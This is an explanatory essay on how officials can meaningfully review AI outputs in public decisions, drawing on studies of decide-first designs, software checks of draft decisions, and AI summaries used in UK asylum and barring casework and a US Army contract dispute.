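Asking a reviewer for her view before she sees the output is one way to find out what she thinks. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos compared several designs of this kind in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They asked 199 people to choose healthier substitutes for ingredients in meals, with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to decide first and could then revise their choice. Others had to wait for the advice or ask for it. Participants relied less on wrong advice under these designs than when they were shown the advice with an explanation. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. Participants disliked the most effective designs.

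Deciding before seeing an AI's advice can also make people reject good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato, Shreya Chappidi and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded provisional findings before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. If the AI is usually right, deciding first could add more errors than it removes.

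The design has another advantage that holds however accurate the system is. Suppose the officer in the case of Mr A, the homeless applicant with epilepsy, records a finding that he is vulnerable and then sees the tool's 81% forecast of a refusal. If she changes her finding, the file will show that she did so after seeing the forecast, and she can be asked what in the evidence changed her mind. If she had seen the forecast first, neither she nor her manager could be sure what she would have concluded without it.

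The main drawback is that the officer has to read the whole file and make a finding before the tool helps her, so an agency that bought the tool to save labour would lose much of the saving. The extra time is easiest to justify when the criterion is evaluative and a wrong refusal would do serious harm.

### Reasons for agreeing

Privacy International found that the Home Office asks officials who use its immigration tool to give reasons only when they disagree with it. This rule discourages overrides, and it also means the Home Office can examine why officials disagreed with the tool but not why they agreed. If the tool has a systematic fault, most of its effects will be in the cases where officials agreed and gave no reasons.

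Requiring officials to give a reason whether they accept or reject a recommendation would complete the record, but it might not make them think more. They could paste the same sentence into every acceptance, or choose "evidence supports recommendation" from a menu. It would be better to ask them a question that requires them to consider the opposite decision.

In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave people research on a subject they already had strong views about. Telling them to be fair and unbiased did little to reduce their bias. Asking them whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had pointed in the other direction reduced it much more.

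A form for reviewers could similarly ask for the strongest evidence against the output and why it did not change the finding. Mr A's officer would then have to look for evidence in his favour before accepting the refusal, and she would be unlikely to miss his sister's statement. An officer could still invent a weak objection and dismiss it, but anyone who compared the form with the file could see what she had left out.

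### Letting the official decide first and software check

The official can also make the decision first and have software review it. The US Social Security Administration, which pays disability benefits, gives its adjudicators a tool that checks their draft decisions for about 30 kinds of quality problem. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes how the agency came to use it.

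The agency decides disability claims in five steps. An adjudicator asks whether the claimant is working, whether they have a severe and lasting impairment, whether it is as serious as one on an official list, whether they can still do their old job, and whether they could do another one. Some of these questions leave little room for judgment, while others require a good deal of judgment about medical evidence.

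Staff who analysed appeals used to write free-form notes, which may have made decisions less consistent. In the 2000s the agency introduced an electronic form that took them through the legal questions in order. The form was based on a decision tree covering about 2,000 possible types of decision. It also recorded the answers as data, so the agency could see which mistakes were common and where.

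According to Glaze and colleagues, nearly all the errors the appeals office found were inadvertent. Adjudicators had probably adopted shortcuts that skipped steps but still usually led to an acceptable result. This is good evidence for using a structured form, because a skipped step leaves a noticeable gap on the form. It is weaker evidence that the form improves thinking, since an adjudicator could choose the result first and then fill in answers that lead to it.

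Checking a draft is a more modest use of software than recommending a result. Suppose a draft states that a claimant can lift no more than ten pounds but could return to work as a furniture mover. Software can flag the contradiction without recommending whether to find the claimant disabled. The adjudicator still has to decide which statement is wrong.

A similar design could reduce mistakes in food benefits. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated it for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households in the United States buy food. After a caseworker makes a preliminary decision, a language model compares the documents, the caseworker's entries and the calculation, and flags any mismatch. An experienced reviewer checks each flag and returns confirmed errors to the caseworker before the state pays the benefit.

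The simulation assumes that the AI flags 80% of the errors it could detect, that 80% of its flags are real, and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they check. Of 100 detectable errors, the AI would flag 80 and raise about 20 false alarms, and reviewers would correct 64. Checking all the flags at five minutes each would take a little over eight hours. Under the main assumptions, using risk scores alone to choose cases for review costs about seven times as much as combining the scores with AI flags.

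These results depend on assumed rates, and nobody has yet shown that an AI tool achieves them on real SNAP files. The AI can also miss a second job that an applicant never mentions, because the documents may contain no trace of it. In the combined version, reviewers who check a flag do not search the rest of that case, so they could check a flagged spelling of an employer's name and miss a larger mistake elsewhere.

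Even so, this order suits the argument for human decisions better than most decision support does. The caseworker has already read the file and made a finding, which is one of the conditions that separate real review from rubber-stamping. The reviewer then receives a specific question, such as whether a payslip shows $410 or $140, and can answer it by looking at the payslip. But caseworkers might become careless because they expect the software to catch their mistakes. The simulation holds their error rates fixed, so it can't show whether this would happen.

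### Checking reasons against rules

Software can also check whether an official's stated reasons fit the law. In California, where SNAP is called CalFresh, counties must send people a notice that explains the legal basis for any decision about their benefit. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) presents a system that tests these explanations in four steps.

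1. A language model helps turn the CalFresh regulations into a fixed vocabulary and a set of logical rules.
2. The system puts the county's explanation and the facts of the case into the same vocabulary.
3. A solver, which is a program that looks for contradictions, tests whether the rules, the facts and the explanation can all be true together.
4. If they can't, the solver identifies a minimal set of statements that conflict and the legal provisions they come from.

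Suppose a household has two monthly incomes, $728.11 and $1,950.30, and its income limit is $2,082.00. Its total income is $2,678.41, which is $596.41 over the limit. The table shows how a check of this kind would treat three invented explanations for refusing the benefit.

| Explanation in the notice | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Your income of $2,678.41 is above the limit of $2,082.00." | Pass | The sum and the comparison are both correct |
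| "Your income of $728.11 is above the limit of $2,082.00." | Fail | $728.11 is below the limit |
| "Your income is too high." | Pass, unless the rules require figures | It contradicts nothing |

The explanation that mentions only $728.11 fails because the county left out the larger income, even though the refusal is correct. For Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla too, a failed check means that the explanation does not justify the decision, not that the decision was wrong. The failure still matters to the household, which would reasonably conclude from the notice that the county had made a mistake.

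The vague explanation shows that a pass can mean very little, because statements can be consistent without proving anything. To show that the facts require a refusal, the solver has to test whether assuming that the household qualifies leads to a contradiction. It does here, because a qualifying household can have an income of at most $2,082.00 and this one has $2,678.41.

The check also depends on the facts entered into it. If the $1,950.30 came from a job that ended last month, the refusal could be wrong even though the arithmetic was correct. Some households, such as those with a disabled member, face different income tests, so the county could apply the wrong limit if a fact were missing from the file. The solver would not detect either problem unless someone had entered the missing fact.

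Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla tried their system on 50 appeals about income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. They report that it found legal violations in explanations that looked reasonable or complete to human readers. The original files were not available, so they reconstructed the explanations from the written appeal decisions. People who appeal are also not typical of everyone who receives a notice. The trial therefore shows that such checks are possible, but not how often counties give bad reasons. Using a language model to translate the regulations is risky too, because one mistranslated rule could affect every case that depends on it.

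### What a check can't settle

A solver can check much less when a criterion is evaluative. In Mr A's case, software could confirm that the officer's note cites the current legal test, that the neurologist's letter records two hospital admissions, and that the note mentions his sister's move on 1 June. It could also confirm that if he is vulnerable, he has a priority need. These checks are useful because they would warn an officer who applied an outdated test or overlooked the sister's statement.

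But the solver can't work out whether Mr A would be "significantly more vulnerable than an ordinary person" if he became homeless, because no rule sets how many seizures or missed tablets would be enough. The designers would have to have the officer fill in that answer, and the solver would accept it as a fact. If she entered "no" without opening the neurologist's letter, and the rest of her note was consistent with it, she would pass.

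A language model could go further and use the note and the file to assess whether the evidence supports the finding. It might well flag that the officer had ignored the sister's move. But its assessment of whether Mr A is vulnerable would be another AI output, which the officer would also have to test against the criterion.

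## Whether criteria can be applied to evidence an AI has summarised

An official may know a file only through an AI's summary of it. She can then choose the right legal test, apply it carefully and write honest reasons, and still get the case wrong because the summary left out a decisive fact or included a made-up one.

Suppose an asylum applicant, Ms C, fled after a militia in her home town threatened to kill her. The official must decide, among other things, whether she could live safely elsewhere in the country. In her interview, Ms C explains that she moved to the capital, where members of the militia found her four months later. An AI condenses the 50-page transcript to a page that includes the sentence "The applicant lived in the capital for four months before leaving the country." An official who relies on that sentence may well find that Ms C could return to the capital. The official's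 note would name the right criterion, cite evidence and state a finding, so the evidence would look properly mapped to the criterion.

Omissions are hard to catch because what the summary does say can still be true. An official can check for invented statements by looking for each of the summary's statements in the transcript, which takes longer if the summary is long. To check for omissions, she has to know what is in the transcript, so the time needed depends on the transcript's length.

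### The White Sands contract

A dispute over a US Army contract involves an alleged fabrication. In May 2025 the Army invited bids for engineering support at White Sands Missile Range, a test site in New Mexico. It chose Southwest Range Services, which already held the contract, over Trax International, whose bid was cheaper. Trax protested to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears complaints from losing bidders. The ratings below come from GAO's 14 May decision, *TRAX International Corporation* (2026).

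| | Trax | Southwest Range |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluated price | $419,992,258 | $449,372,096 |
| Management and staffing | Outstanding (1 significant strength, 2 strengths) | Outstanding (2 significant strengths, 4 strengths) |
| Continuity of operations | Good (2 strengths, 1 weakness) | Outstanding (3 significant strengths) |
| Past performance | Substantial confidence | Substantial confidence |
| Small business participation | Outstanding | Outstanding |

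Under the tender documents, the non-price factors together counted for significantly more than price. The official who chose the winner decided that Southwest Range's technical advantage was worth an extra $29.4 million, about 6.5% of its price.

The Army assigned Trax's proposal one weakness, which concerned its plan for reassigning existing staff. The evaluators recorded that Trax would do this by mirroring the range's organisational structure. Trax objected that the relevant section described no such plan and that the proposal mentioned "mirroring" only once, in a different section. The Army conceded that it had assigned the weakness by mistake.

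GAO still denied the protest. A losing bidder must show that it would have had a substantial chance of winning without the error. The official had listed the weakness but did not rely on it when explaining why Southwest Range was better. The weakness also belonged to the less important of the two technical subfactors. GAO rejected Trax's other complaints, including an alleged conflict of interest.

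GAO's decision does not mention AI. The allegation that the Army used AI comes from a lawsuit Trax filed in the US Court of Federal Claims in late July 2026. According to Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award*, Trax alleges that the AI tool hallucinated several times and that the mistaken weakness was a "classic AI hallucination" that none of the evaluators checked. The Army declined to comment on the litigation, and the court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. The Army's concession is equally consistent with an evaluator misreading the proposal.

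Trax argues that removing the weakness could have changed the result, given the difference in price. This seems unlikely, because Trax would still have had two ordinary strengths on that subfactor against three significant ones. Trax also alleges that the Army's records do not show whether a person or an AI tool identified Southwest Range's strengths. This could matter more, because the official did rely on those strengths.

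GAO checked several of the strengths against the proposals and found support for them. For example, the Army had credited Southwest Range with planning to keep all the existing staff, but Trax pointed to a figure of 97% in Southwest Range's proposal. GAO read the surrounding pages and found that the 97% described the start of the previous contract in 2019, and that Southwest Range planned to keep everyone under the new one. This kind of check works whether a person or an AI wrote the strength, but it can't show whether an evaluator made the same check before the award.

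Bidders may struggle to prove that AI caused an error. Washington Technology reports that another company, Salient CRGT, alleged improper use of AI to evaluate bids. GAO treated that allegation as abandoned and dismissed it in January 2026. David Timm, a lawyer, expects more such protests but thinks they will be harder to win because agencies don't disclose their use of AI.

### Asylum interviews and country policy

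In 2024 the Home Office piloted two asylum tools, one that summarises interviews and one that searches country policy. Officials given the interview summaries reviewed transcripts an average of 23 minutes faster than a comparison group, a saving of 32%. The policy search tool saved 37 minutes per case. The Home Office checked a sample of decisions and found similar quality with and without each tool.

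We can learn little about bad summaries from that result, because specialists had read every summary and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete before the officials saw them. Even so, 23% of the users surveyed were not fully confident in the summaries, though this was only about six people out of 26. To keep the pilot simple, the designers had left out references showing where in the transcript the information came from, and some officials said they saved little time without them.

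The Home Office extended the interview tool to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026. By July, specialists had checked 203 live summaries. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports from official disclosures that 45 of them, or 22%, failed. Specialists then rechecked 56 that had failed or raised concerns, and failed 30, about 15% of the original sample. Both rates are higher than the pilot's 9%, but the Home Office appears to have used a different test, so the comparison is rough.

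Under the live test, a summary fails if specialists consider it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it a low score for factual consistency. They also score it on whether it leaves out the most important facts, but a low score on this alone can't fail it. A summary with a very large gap might still fail as not useful. Ms C's summary, which is accurate and helpful on most points, could easily pass.

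Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* criticises the Home Office for checking only 0.3% of the summaries. That percentage is an estimate based on the number of cases handled, because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries it produced. Even a small share can be enough to measure errors. If the specialists chose the 203 summaries at random, the first-stage failure rate for all summaries was probably between 17% and 28%. But checking so few does almost nothing for applicants whose summaries were not checked.

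Norris, then the minister responsible, told Parliament in April that specialists were still testing the policy search tool, but his successor confirmed in August that they had stopped, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. Both tools use GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so these error rates may not apply to newer models.

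### The legal opinion and the government's reply

In March 2026, the Open Rights Group published a legal opinion it had commissioned, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*. The lawyers start from the rule that an official deciding an asylum claim must consider all the material facts, both from the interview and about the applicant's country. If an official relies on a summary that leaves out an important fact, the decision may be unlawful because the official overlooked relevant evidence or made a material error of fact. The lawyers also think the Home Office risks breaching its duty to inquire if it does not properly assess the tools' accuracy.

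They argue that fairness requires the Home Office to tell applicants about the tools and give them the summaries. It does neither. The opinion is advice to a campaign group, based on public information, and is not a court ruling.

A Home Office spokesperson replied that "AI will not decide asylum claims" and that trained officials would continue to make the decisions, according to Newswav's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases could be unlawful*. This does not answer the objection that officials may decide on incomplete information. Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) makes the same point about requiring a human to sign off the decision.

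The government's better answer is its rule that officials must read all the evidence. The lawyers had found no clear guidance requiring this, but Norris told Parliament in April that quality checks cover whether officials considered every document. An official who follows the rule will read the passage in which the militia finds Ms C.

It is less clear how the rule fits with the time saved. The pilot figures imply that officials took about 72 minutes to review a transcript without a summary and 49 minutes with one. Illingworth infers that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. But officials in the pilot described the summaries as a refresher, so some may instead have read the transcript once and used the summary when they returned to the case. Readers may also get through a long interview faster if they already know the outline. The published figures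 don't show whether officials used the summaries in these ways or skipped pages, and only skipping pages would endanger Ms C.

The Home Office has promised updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The independent inspector of borders and immigration has asked the Open Rights Group for more information while choosing topics for next year's inspections, but has not confirmed an investigation.

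### Referrals about people who work with children

The Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) keeps the UK's lists of people barred from working with children or vulnerable adults. Employers must refer certain cases to it, and a caseworker reads the evidence and decides what to do next. In October 2026 the DBS published a transparency record for a tool that summarises these referrals. Illingworth (2026) quotes the record at length in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children*.

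The tool extracts key information from the evidence and gives a citation for each point. Caseworkers see the summary when they first open a case, at triage. About 16 caseworkers handle roughly 1,200 cases a month, or three or four each per working day. The DBS tested the tool on made-up data, then on 15 redacted training cases, then on about 140 real cases. It has not published an accuracy figure.

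According to the record, caseworkers still review the evidence and make all the decisions. If triage is their only task, they have about two hours per case, which should be enough to read many of the files. The record lists undue reliance on summaries as a risk, with remedies that include training, mandatory review of the source material and quality checks.

Software also checks that the passages the tool retrieved support everything in the summary. Illingworth points out that these checks can't detect a page the tool never retrieved. A summary could omit that page and still be faithful to everything else, with citations that all work. The quality checks might find the gap, but only if the person doing them reads the original file.

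Such a gap matters because of what the stated criteria require. According to its guide to referrals, the DBS initially assesses a discretionary case by looking for evidence of "relevant conduct" or of a risk of harm from the person's thoughts or beliefs. The person must also be doing the kind of work the lists cover, have done it before, or be someone who might do it in the future. Suppose a school refers a teaching assistant, and the only clear evidence of relevant conduct is a second child's statement on page 37. A caseworker who applies the criteria to a summary without that statement could reasonably close the case.

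An error that counts against the teaching assistant is more likely to come to light than a missed statement against them, which they have no reason to point out. Before the DBS bars someone, it sends them the information it is relying on and gives them eight weeks to respond.

### The case for using summaries

Officials relied on selective accounts long before they had AI. A neurologist's letter condenses several appointments into a page, and an interview transcript covers only what the interviewer thought to ask. An official who read a transcript three weeks ago is working from memory, which also loses details. A fair test of an AI summary would compare the decisions officials make with it to those they make in practice without it.

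Those decisions are often poor. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) reports that the Home Office's main asylum units had for over two years missed their quality targets, which required at least 75% of decisions and interviews to achieve one of the top two quality scores. An AI summary could help if it pointed out something an official had missed in the transcript.

If the same AI model summarises thousands of files, it may leave out the same kind of fact every time. Human summaries mostly avoid this risk because different colleagues tend to miss different things. But a repeated fault is easier to find by sampling, and the Home Office could then correct it everywhere at once.

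Time saved on easy cases could also go to hard ones. Saving 23 minutes on each of 1,000 cases would free about 383 hours, enough to reread roughly 320 of the transcripts. But managers would have to allow this, and Tuckett found that they focused on productivity, with little or no equivalent emphasis on quality. It is also unclear whether the Home Office has saved time overall. The Electronic Immigration Network reports that the Open Rights Group found about 42% fewer initial decisions per month since April 2026 than in the same period of 2025. Staffing and priorities also affect that number, so it doesn't show that the tools slowed the work.

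Officials also need a way to recognise the hard cases. If they use the summary for this, a missing fact can make a hard case look easy, as with the teaching assistant.

### What each safeguard would catch

The table compares five safeguards. The cost of reading the whole source comes from the asylum pilot, and the other entries are judgments rather than measurements.

| Safeguard | Main cost | Inventions caught | Omissions caught |
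|---|---|---|---|
| Links to source passages | Building them, then seconds per link | Most, if the official opens the links | None directly |
| Reading the source for decisive facts | Perhaps 10 minutes per case | Those about the facts checked | Those the official knows to look for |
| Reading the whole source | Up to 23 minutes per case, the full saving | Nearly all | Most |
| Expert checks on a sample | An hour or more per sampled case | Common ones, mainly to help later cases | Common ones, if a missing fact counts as a failure |
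| Showing the affected person | Translation, replies and delay | Those that harm the person | Those that harm the person |

Links make it much faster to check what is in the summary. If the mistaken weakness at White Sands had included a link to Trax's proposal, an evaluator could have found the mistake in a minute or two. But a link to a single sentence can still mislead, as the 97% figure would have without the pages around it. An office could also require the official to cite the original document in her note instead of the summary, so that she has a reason to open the original.

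Replacing the summary with an index of the transcript would let the official read Ms C's own words, so a paraphrase could not mislead them. But if the index left out the passage about the militia, the official would be just as likely to miss it as with a summary that left it out.

Reading for decisive facts works best if the official lists those facts before she sees the summary. In Ms C's case, the official would want to know where else Ms C had lived and what happened there. Searching the transcript for every mention of the capital would take a few minutes and reveal the militia's presence there. This method fails when nobody would think to look for the decisive fact. For example, Ms C might mention, while describing her old job, that the militia's commander now runs the national police.

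An official has a good chance of noticing that only if she reads the whole source. Doing so removes most of the time saving for anyone who would otherwise have skipped pages, although the summary could still refresh her memory later. If she reads the transcript first, she can use the summary to check her own reading.

Sampling takes little time because specialists read only a few files, but they need to read the source before the summary and write down which facts matter. Otherwise a fluent summary may influence what they look for. The Home Office could improve its present test by failing any summary that omits a fact that could change the decision. Relying on officials to report bad summaries takes even less time, but officials who have read only the summary can't tell what it omits, and the inbox for these reports received only seven in four months, according to Illingworth.

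The affected person can often find an omission faster than anyone else. Ms C would see at once that the sentence about the capital left out why she fled it. Asylum applicants can already correct the record of their interview, so the Home Office could let them correct the summary in a similar way. At White Sands, Trax knew its own proposal well enough to identify the weakness wrongly attributed to it, but by then the Army had awarded the contract.

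This safeguard works only if someone knows enough to spot a problem with the summary and has a reason to object. Ms C has no incentive to report that the summary left out a contradiction in her account, and some applicants will have no lawyer or interpreter to help them check the summary. In a barring case, the school that made the referral would be better placed than the teaching assistant to notice the missing statement, though privacy rules might limit what the DBS could show the school.

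Offices could therefore decide when to require full reading by considering who would notice a mistake and how much harm it would do. Refusing asylum can send someone back to danger, so spending an extra 23 minutes before a refusal is worthwhile, even though the applicant may be able to appeal. At the DBS, the case for reading the whole file is strongest before a caseworker closes a referral, because the child on page 37 will probably never learn that she was left out of the summary.
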